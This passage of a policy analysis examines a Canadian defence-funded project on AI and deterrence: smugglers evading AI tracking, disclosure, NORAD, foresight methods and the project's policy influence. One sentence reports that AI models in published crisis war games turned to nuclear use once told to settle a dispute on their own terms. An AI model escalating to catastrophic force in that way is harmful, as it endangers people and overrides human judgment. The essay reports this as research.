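The one concrete case from the interviews comes from the Mediterranean, where the European Union used AI to intercept more of the boats carrying people to Italy and Spain. The authorities soon realised that smugglers were sending out misleading cellular data to confuse the tracking. The method makes sense because border agencies use phone signals to find boats, and a phone is easy to put somewhere else. The article gives no date or figures for the case and doesn't name the official who reported it.

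Wilner and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation a success because it forces the adversary to spend resources and makes some activities less feasible, which is how deterrence by denial works. They also see it as a failure, since it produces more sophisticated adversaries and new kinds of crime. The invented numbers from the worked example illustrate how both readings can be correct. Before AI, a smuggler's expected profit was 8 − 4, or 4. With AI in place and a trick that cuts the chance of capture to 25 percent, it is 7.5 − 5, or 2.5, before he pays for the trick. If the trick costs 1, he makes 1.5 and keeps going, while a competitor with higher fuel bills may drop out. If it costs more than 2.5, he stops too.

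The useful measure is therefore the cost of evasion relative to the profit that remains. Researchers would need to know the prices smugglers charge, the number of boats that set out, and the share that get through, both before and after the AI was introduced. Higher prices and fewer departures would suggest denial, while steady departures and a recovering success rate would suggest that the smugglers had found a cheap way to evade the AI. Border agencies are most likely to have interception figures, but these can't distinguish the two outcomes because they fall both when fewer boats sail and when the decoys improve.

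The count also has to include other routes. Newsday reported that irregular arrivals in Crete tripled in 2025, to about 20,000, while irregular migration to Europe as a whole fell by 26 percent. Newsday didn't connect either change with AI. But a researcher would conclude from the Cretan figures alone that deterrence was collapsing, and might conclude from the European total alone that it was working.

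### Ethics and national habits

Several interviewees expected ethics to limit what governments do with AI. Thorsten Wetzling of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung traced differences among European countries to their history and strategic culture. Wilner and colleagues place Germany, whose experience of authoritarian rule has made it keen on regulation and oversight, at one end of the range and Israel, where an unnamed interviewee reported "little resistance" to new technology in national security, at the other. Simona Soare of the International Institute for Strategic Studies instead distinguished democracies from non-democracies. But Israel is a democracy at the permissive end, so strategic culture probably explains at least part of the variation.

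The article's example of a state with few limits is China, which surveils Uighurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The evidence comes from an American official and a magazine article. Because it concerns a government's control over its own population, it is of little use for judging whether the same technology would deter another state.

It is less clear how ethics affects an adversary's decision. A European interviewee said that several people screen any information from AI before anyone acts on it. This screening could weaken a threat by slowing the response, or strengthen it by preventing mistakes that get a system shut down. Ethics is also connected to disclosure, a link the article does not explore. An agency that has to justify its AI in public must describe it to some extent, so democratic oversight may push governments to signal more than their intelligence services would like.

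### Evidence from one side

Wilner and colleagues don't say how they chose their experts, what they asked them or how they analysed the answers. They mention "dozens" of interviews and consultations but don't give a separate count for each. Nine people appear in the article, seven of them by name. Three of the seven had worked in British intelligence or national security. None of the seven has a Canadian or American affiliation, although the team consulted experts in both countries. When the article attributes a view to "several" experts, readers can't tell whether the rest agreed.

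Short articles for a general audience seldom include such details. A journal paper normally would, but none seems to have followed. Carleton University lists no such paper among Wilner's recent publications, and RUSI's *Dr Casey Babb* gives the subject of Babb's 2022 doctorate as cyberattacks by authoritarian regimes. In an essay for the Canadian Global Affairs Institute, Wilner (2022) called the findings of his IDEaS research "inherently speculative". The findings he listed were predictions from the theory papers, including hyper-coercion and pre-emption, and he didn't mention the interviews.

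Saunders worked for a border agency and could speak with some authority about what such agencies publish. Palmer knew how information moves between services. Neither could observe what smugglers believe about their chances, which the decision rule depends on. The team reports no interviews with smugglers, hackers or officials of hostile governments. Some of these people would be hard to reach, but researchers could interview convicted smugglers, as criminologists have long interviewed convicted burglars about how they choose houses.

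Interviews with officials remain a common way to study the subject. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, also draws on conversations with senior national security leaders. Such interviews can reveal what defenders worry about, but not whether they have understood their opponents.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications to Deterrence* proposes experiments instead. Classical deterrence theory mainly emphasizes how damaging a war would be, while perfect deterrence theory emphasizes whether each side would prefer carrying out its threat to backing down. The two theories make conflicting predictions, and the paper argues that neither has been tested enough to guide AI that advises policymakers. Volunteers would play the Mutual Deterrence Game, in which each side can challenge the other or leave it alone. Researchers would study how the players'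 choices vary with their aversion to risk and with how far ahead they think about the opponent's reasoning.

The human experiments are still a proposal. The paper's result comes from a simulation in which a program that learns by trial and error played the game repeatedly and inferred what its opponent cared about, such as an unequal outcome or the defender's losses. This shows that software can learn such preferences in a game, but it isn't evidence that software could do the same with a real government, which acts rarely and often hides its reasons.

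Experiments would still be a good way to test the disclosure finding. Researchers could give volunteers the payoffs from the worked example, raise the chance of capture secretly for one group and openly for another, and count how many in each group attack. They could announce the increase to a third group along with a hint about evasion. Unlike the interviewees, the researchers would know the true chance of capture, what each volunteer believed and how many chose not to attack.

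However, the rules of a game can decide its outcome. In crisis games described in War on the Rocks, AI models looked for ways out of the crisis until the organisers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and then the models began using nuclear weapons. Games with human volunteers have a different problem, because a student who stands to lose a few dollars may take risks that a smuggler facing prison would not.

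## What did the project offer Canadian defence policy?

DND requested tools, techniques and concepts in Challenge 10. Wilner's team published concepts, a survey of other scholars' work and the judgments of the experts it interviewed, but no tools or techniques. No forecasting tool from the project appears to be public, and the team published no game-theory model. The concept of hyper-coercion comes closest to the forecasting capability on DND's list, but it is a claim about the effect accurate predictions would have on an adversary and doesn't give analysts a way to make them.

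The call accepted concepts on their own, so the project met its terms. But a concept takes a defence ministry more work to use than software does, because someone must first turn it into a plan or an exercise, and the published work does not do this.

DND must hold at least one report from the project, which it used to judge the first stage, but neither that report nor any briefing to the department appears to be public. Carleton University lists no workshops under the IDEaS awards in its profile of Wilner. It credits him with training more than 1,400 public servants in strategic foresight since 2017, including at workshops for DND, but that work began before the project and Carleton does not connect the two.

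### The Ottawa conference

The best-documented event connected to the project was "AI: Implications for Defence, National Security and Intelligence", held at Carleton University on 24 and 25 February 2020. MINDS paid for it, so it accompanied the IDEaS research rather than being one of its products. Proposal Forge's *Norman Paterson School of International Affairs, Carleton University*, a copy of the federal grant record, lists a grant of C$48,433.90 for six panels and a keynote lecture. The university expected 60 participants from academia, think tanks, government, the military and private companies.

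The themes went well beyond deterrence. Wilner told the university that companies develop much of AI for their own purposes and sometimes have difficult relations with governments, as Google's concerns after working with the Pentagon had shown. Policymakers also worried about who controls AI, what data it learns from, and whether people keep control of weapons. He said that armed forces already used AI for logistics, training and veterans' affairs, and he expected them to start using it to identify targets, which the Maven system later did in Iran. He wanted the conference to build concepts first and then, "hopefully", some policy.

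The organisers planned to submit a special issue to a journal, give presentations and write a newspaper article. The grant record lists these only as plans, and Carleton's announcement came out before the event, so neither shows whether the organisers carried them out.

### Advice written for Washington

Canada paid for the research, but Wilner and colleagues ended their 2021 Lawfare article with advice to the United States, probably because Lawfare's readers are largely American. The researchers want Washington to signal what its AI can do and how it intends to use it, without helping adversaries adapt and while meeting its allies' differing ethical standards. They warn that challengers may surprise the United States with new forms of coercion if it fails to think creatively about this. They do not rank these aims or say which agency should pursue them.

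Canada would have to adapt the advice because it controls only part of the deterrent threat. Suppose Canadian sensors watch the northern approaches to the continent, but any serious response depends on the United States. An intruder fails only if Canada detects it and the United States then responds, so *p* in the decision rule is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20, the intruder stays away once *p* passes one third. If Canada detects 40 percent of intrusions, the United States must respond to about 83 percent of those to deter the intruder. If AI doubles the detection rate to 80 percent, and the intruder knows it, a response rate of about 42 percent is enough. Better Canadian detection can make up for some doubt about American resolve, but it won't deter an intruder who expects no response.

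Disclosure also becomes a joint decision. If Canada publicises a NORAD sensor, it may reveal an American secret, but if the United States insists on secrecy, Canada loses the sensor's deterrent value. The United States is also supposed to meet its allies' ethical standards, including Canada's, so Canada has a reason to settle in advance how much of a NORAD response a machine may start without human approval. The article does not discuss these problems.

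### A Canadian version

Wilner (2022) addressed Canada's position directly in an essay for the Canadian Global Affairs Institute. He covered nuclear, conventional, cyber and space deterrence, as well as information and emerging technology. He based his argument on published research and recent events, chiefly the war in Ukraine, and collected no new data.

Wilner's most specific proposal concerns the government's plan to modernise NORAD with better radar, space-based surveillance and new sensors. The plan's stated purpose is earlier and more accurate warning, but Wilner thought the equipment could also deter adversaries if they knew they would have trouble getting past it. He wrote that "[a]mbiguity won't easily serve Canada's deterrent objective" and suggested that Canada and the United States publicise the equipment's capabilities through open technical tests, speeches, reports and joint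 displays, without revealing sensitive technology.

Of the advice connected with the project, this comes closest to something a government could carry out. It applies Finkelstein's compromise between publicity and secrecy to equipment that Canada was about to buy. A public test in which NORAD tracks a target missile would show observers that the system had found the missile without showing them how. It would also be one version of the demonstration that the 2021 article called for but did not describe.

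Wilner was less careful about speed. He supported a "connected battlespace", a network that would link both countries' sensors, satellites and AI so that leaders could respond faster than their adversaries, and he expected it to strengthen even nuclear deterrence. Later in the same essay he warned that AI could shift the military balance in favour of pre-emption. He did not reconcile the two claims. Extra warning time is stabilising only if a rival expects leaders to use it to deliberate.

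Wilner thought Canada could rely less on its allies against cyberattacks. They might help deter an attack that destroyed civilian infrastructure across the country, but not lesser attacks below the threshold for an allied response. He therefore wanted Canada to announce which kinds of attack it would retaliate against, and to use the whole government to do so. The military and the signals intelligence agency could strike back, prosecutors could bring charges, and the foreign ministry could impose sanctions. AI plays little part in this proposal, which draws more on his earlier research on cyber deterrence.

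Wilner also recommended that Canada study the American practice of publishing intelligence to pressure an adversary. Washington released declassified findings almost daily around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a White House official said the aim was to stop a war. The releases are good evidence that a government can reveal secrets quickly when it wants to, but since Russia invaded anyway, they offer little evidence that doing so deters anyone.

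The essay's section on emerging technology consists largely of questions about hypersonic missiles, lasers, drone swarms, gene editing and quantum computing. After restating some of the project's predictions about AI, Wilner advised DND to keep funding research on deterrence and to give researchers more chances to test new concepts. He also wanted closer links between government, industry and universities, so that ideas would reach the people who buy equipment. Wilner received money from DND, so he had an obvious interest in continued funding. His advice on testing is more valuable, because nobody had tested the project's own concepts.

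IDEaS already runs such tests, which it calls sandboxes, for equipment. At one in Alberta in 2024, 15 teams from five countries demonstrated counter-drone systems to military experts, according to the Department of National Defence's *2024-2025 IDEaS Annual Report*. The equivalent test for a deterrence concept would probably be a crisis game. DND has since paid for games of roughly this kind. Its *Funding Results*, a list of MINDS grants, includes C$50,000 in 2025–26 to an institute in Prague for two tabletop exercises on how allies can detect, deter and defend against Chinese escalation in the Taiwan Strait and Russian escalation on NATO's eastern flank. The list does not connect the exercises with Wilner's proposal.

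### From forecasting to foresight

DND had asked for forecasting, which estimates how likely an event is, but Wilner's other policy work relied on strategic foresight, which aims to prepare people for several possible futures at once. In *Cyber Futures*, a working paper for Canadian policymakers, Wilner (2020) called predicting the future impossible and explained how to do this kind of preparation.

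In this method, researchers first map the subject, covering society, technology, the environment, economics, politics and values. They then scan for "weak signals", early signs of a change that could matter, and group related signals into broader insights. Finally, they write scenarios. One technique combines the extremes of two uncertain trends to produce four scenarios. In Wilner's example, NATO's future depends on whether American leadership and European support are each strong or weak. An official can then check whether a plan would work in all four scenarios. The method yields no probabilities, so a defender cannot use it to estimate how likely an attack is or how close a challenger is to its break-even point.

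*Cyber Futures* also drew on the IDEaS research. Wilner wrote that AI Deterrence had helped inform the paper's findings, and he cited a March 2020 interview for the project with an anonymous GCHQ mathematician in London. He cited it only for a remark that many people think of AI as advanced data analysis. A passage much closer to the project's theory, on authorities who can "predict and preempt" an adversary's behaviour, came from graduate students in Wilner's foresight course in December 2019. The students may have picked up the idea from him, but he credited their work and not the IDEaS research.

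Two of Wilner's foresight students, Hannah Diegel and Sean Murphy, later worked on a project on emerging technology and Canadian defence that he led with Stephanie Carvin. The research-funding organisation Mitacs supported it, and the aerospace and defence company Collins Aerospace was the industry partner. Carleton dates the grant to 2020–2022. The project started from the premise that research on military technology had concentrated on ethics, privacy, human rights and governance, and had neglected strategy, recruitment, training and alliance politics. AI Deterrence had started from a similar premise.

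In 2025 Wilner and Ryan Atkinson published *Artificial Intelligence and National Defence: A Strategic Foresight Analysis* with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. As the title indicates, Wilner again used foresight, on a subject much broader than deterrence.

Wilner's latest grant is for work on deepfakes, one of the nine effects in the theory papers. Carleton says his MINDS grants, including one from 2025, support work on AI and deterrence. The Department of National Defence's official record, *Deepfakes in National Defence*, describes a narrower project. DND agreed to pay Carleton C$48,480 between November 2025 and November 2026 for a study of how Canada's forces could counter or use deepfakes. The record does not name Wilner, but the grant is almost certainly his, because the money went to his school and Carleton lists deepfakes as tools of coercion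 among his current projects. The grant shows that DND still considered the subject worth studying, but not that it had adopted anything he wrote about it earlier.

### Use by the department

There appears to be no public policy document that cites the project, and no public statement from an official that credits it. Either would be good evidence that DND used the project.

The Department of National Defence's (DND, 2024) AI strategy, an obvious place for the project's ideas to appear, commits the department and the armed forces to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. The strategy is a plan for adopting AI, and its five lines of effort are fielding systems, managing change, ethics and safety, training, and partnerships. In the foreword and the opening case for AI, DND worries about keeping up with allies and losing its advantage over adversaries, but does not discuss how to make adversaries aware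 of what Canadian AI can do, which was the main concern of Wilner's interviewees.

One of the strategy's examples does overlap with his theory. Defence scientists trained software on three years of sensor data from navy ships. In early tests, it predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 percent of the time, though it also raised false alarms. If Wilner is right about logistics, a fleet that breaks down less often makes a threat more credible. DND presents the work as a way to protect sailors and keep operations running. The navy asked for it in 2018, before Wilner published his first paper on AI and deterrence.

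DND's strategy also left out general AI, as Wilner's 2019 paper had. That choice was so common that it isn't evidence DND had read his work.

According to the Department of National Defence's *MINDS Defence Policy Challenges*, Canada's 2024 defence policy, *Our North, Strong and Free*, funds new capabilities to deter threats to the continent and links them to NATO's deterrence. But deterrence was already a theme of Canada's 2017 defence policy, which also announced IDEaS. The documents support the view that government policy influenced Wilner's project, not the reverse.

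IDEaS has returned to both halves of Challenge 10. In October 2024 it opened a contest for models that forecast instability around the world using statistics, machine learning and public data, and it gave ten entrants C$25,000 each to develop their ideas. The Department of National Defence's *Pacific Foresight* call seeks strategies, methods and technologies to strengthen deterrence in the Indo-Pacific, including ways to track China's activities and simulate possible crises. Its wording resembles Challenge 10's, which suggests that the first round of Proactive Deterrence projects had not met the department's need for forecasting. The resemblance does not show that Wilner's findings influenced the new call, because the department wrote Challenge 10 before it funded him.

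Even officials who liked the project's ideas might have struggled to apply them. Engen found in *When the Teeth Eat the Tail* (2023) that Canada's defence establishment had already done much of the thinking about AI but was badly placed to introduce it on a large scale. Its branches run separate computer systems and buying processes, and its record-keeping has been in disarray since the cuts of the 1990s. The armed forces also tend to move their leaders to new jobs every two or three years, so an officer who read Wilner's final report in 2021 had probably changed posts by the time the AI strategy came out.

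Wilner has had plenty of access to the people who make defence policy. He co-directs Triple Helix, a MINDS-funded network that began in 2023 with a focus on emerging technology and continental defence, and now helps DND explain its needs to industry. According to the programme of an *AI in Defence Conference*, a lieutenant-general gave the keynote on priorities, and Wilner briefed the working groups and helped report their conclusions. Officials can pick up ideas at such meetings without ever citing a paper. But they also heard from companies, other academics and their own colleagues, so a later policy that matched Wilner's advice might have come from someone else.
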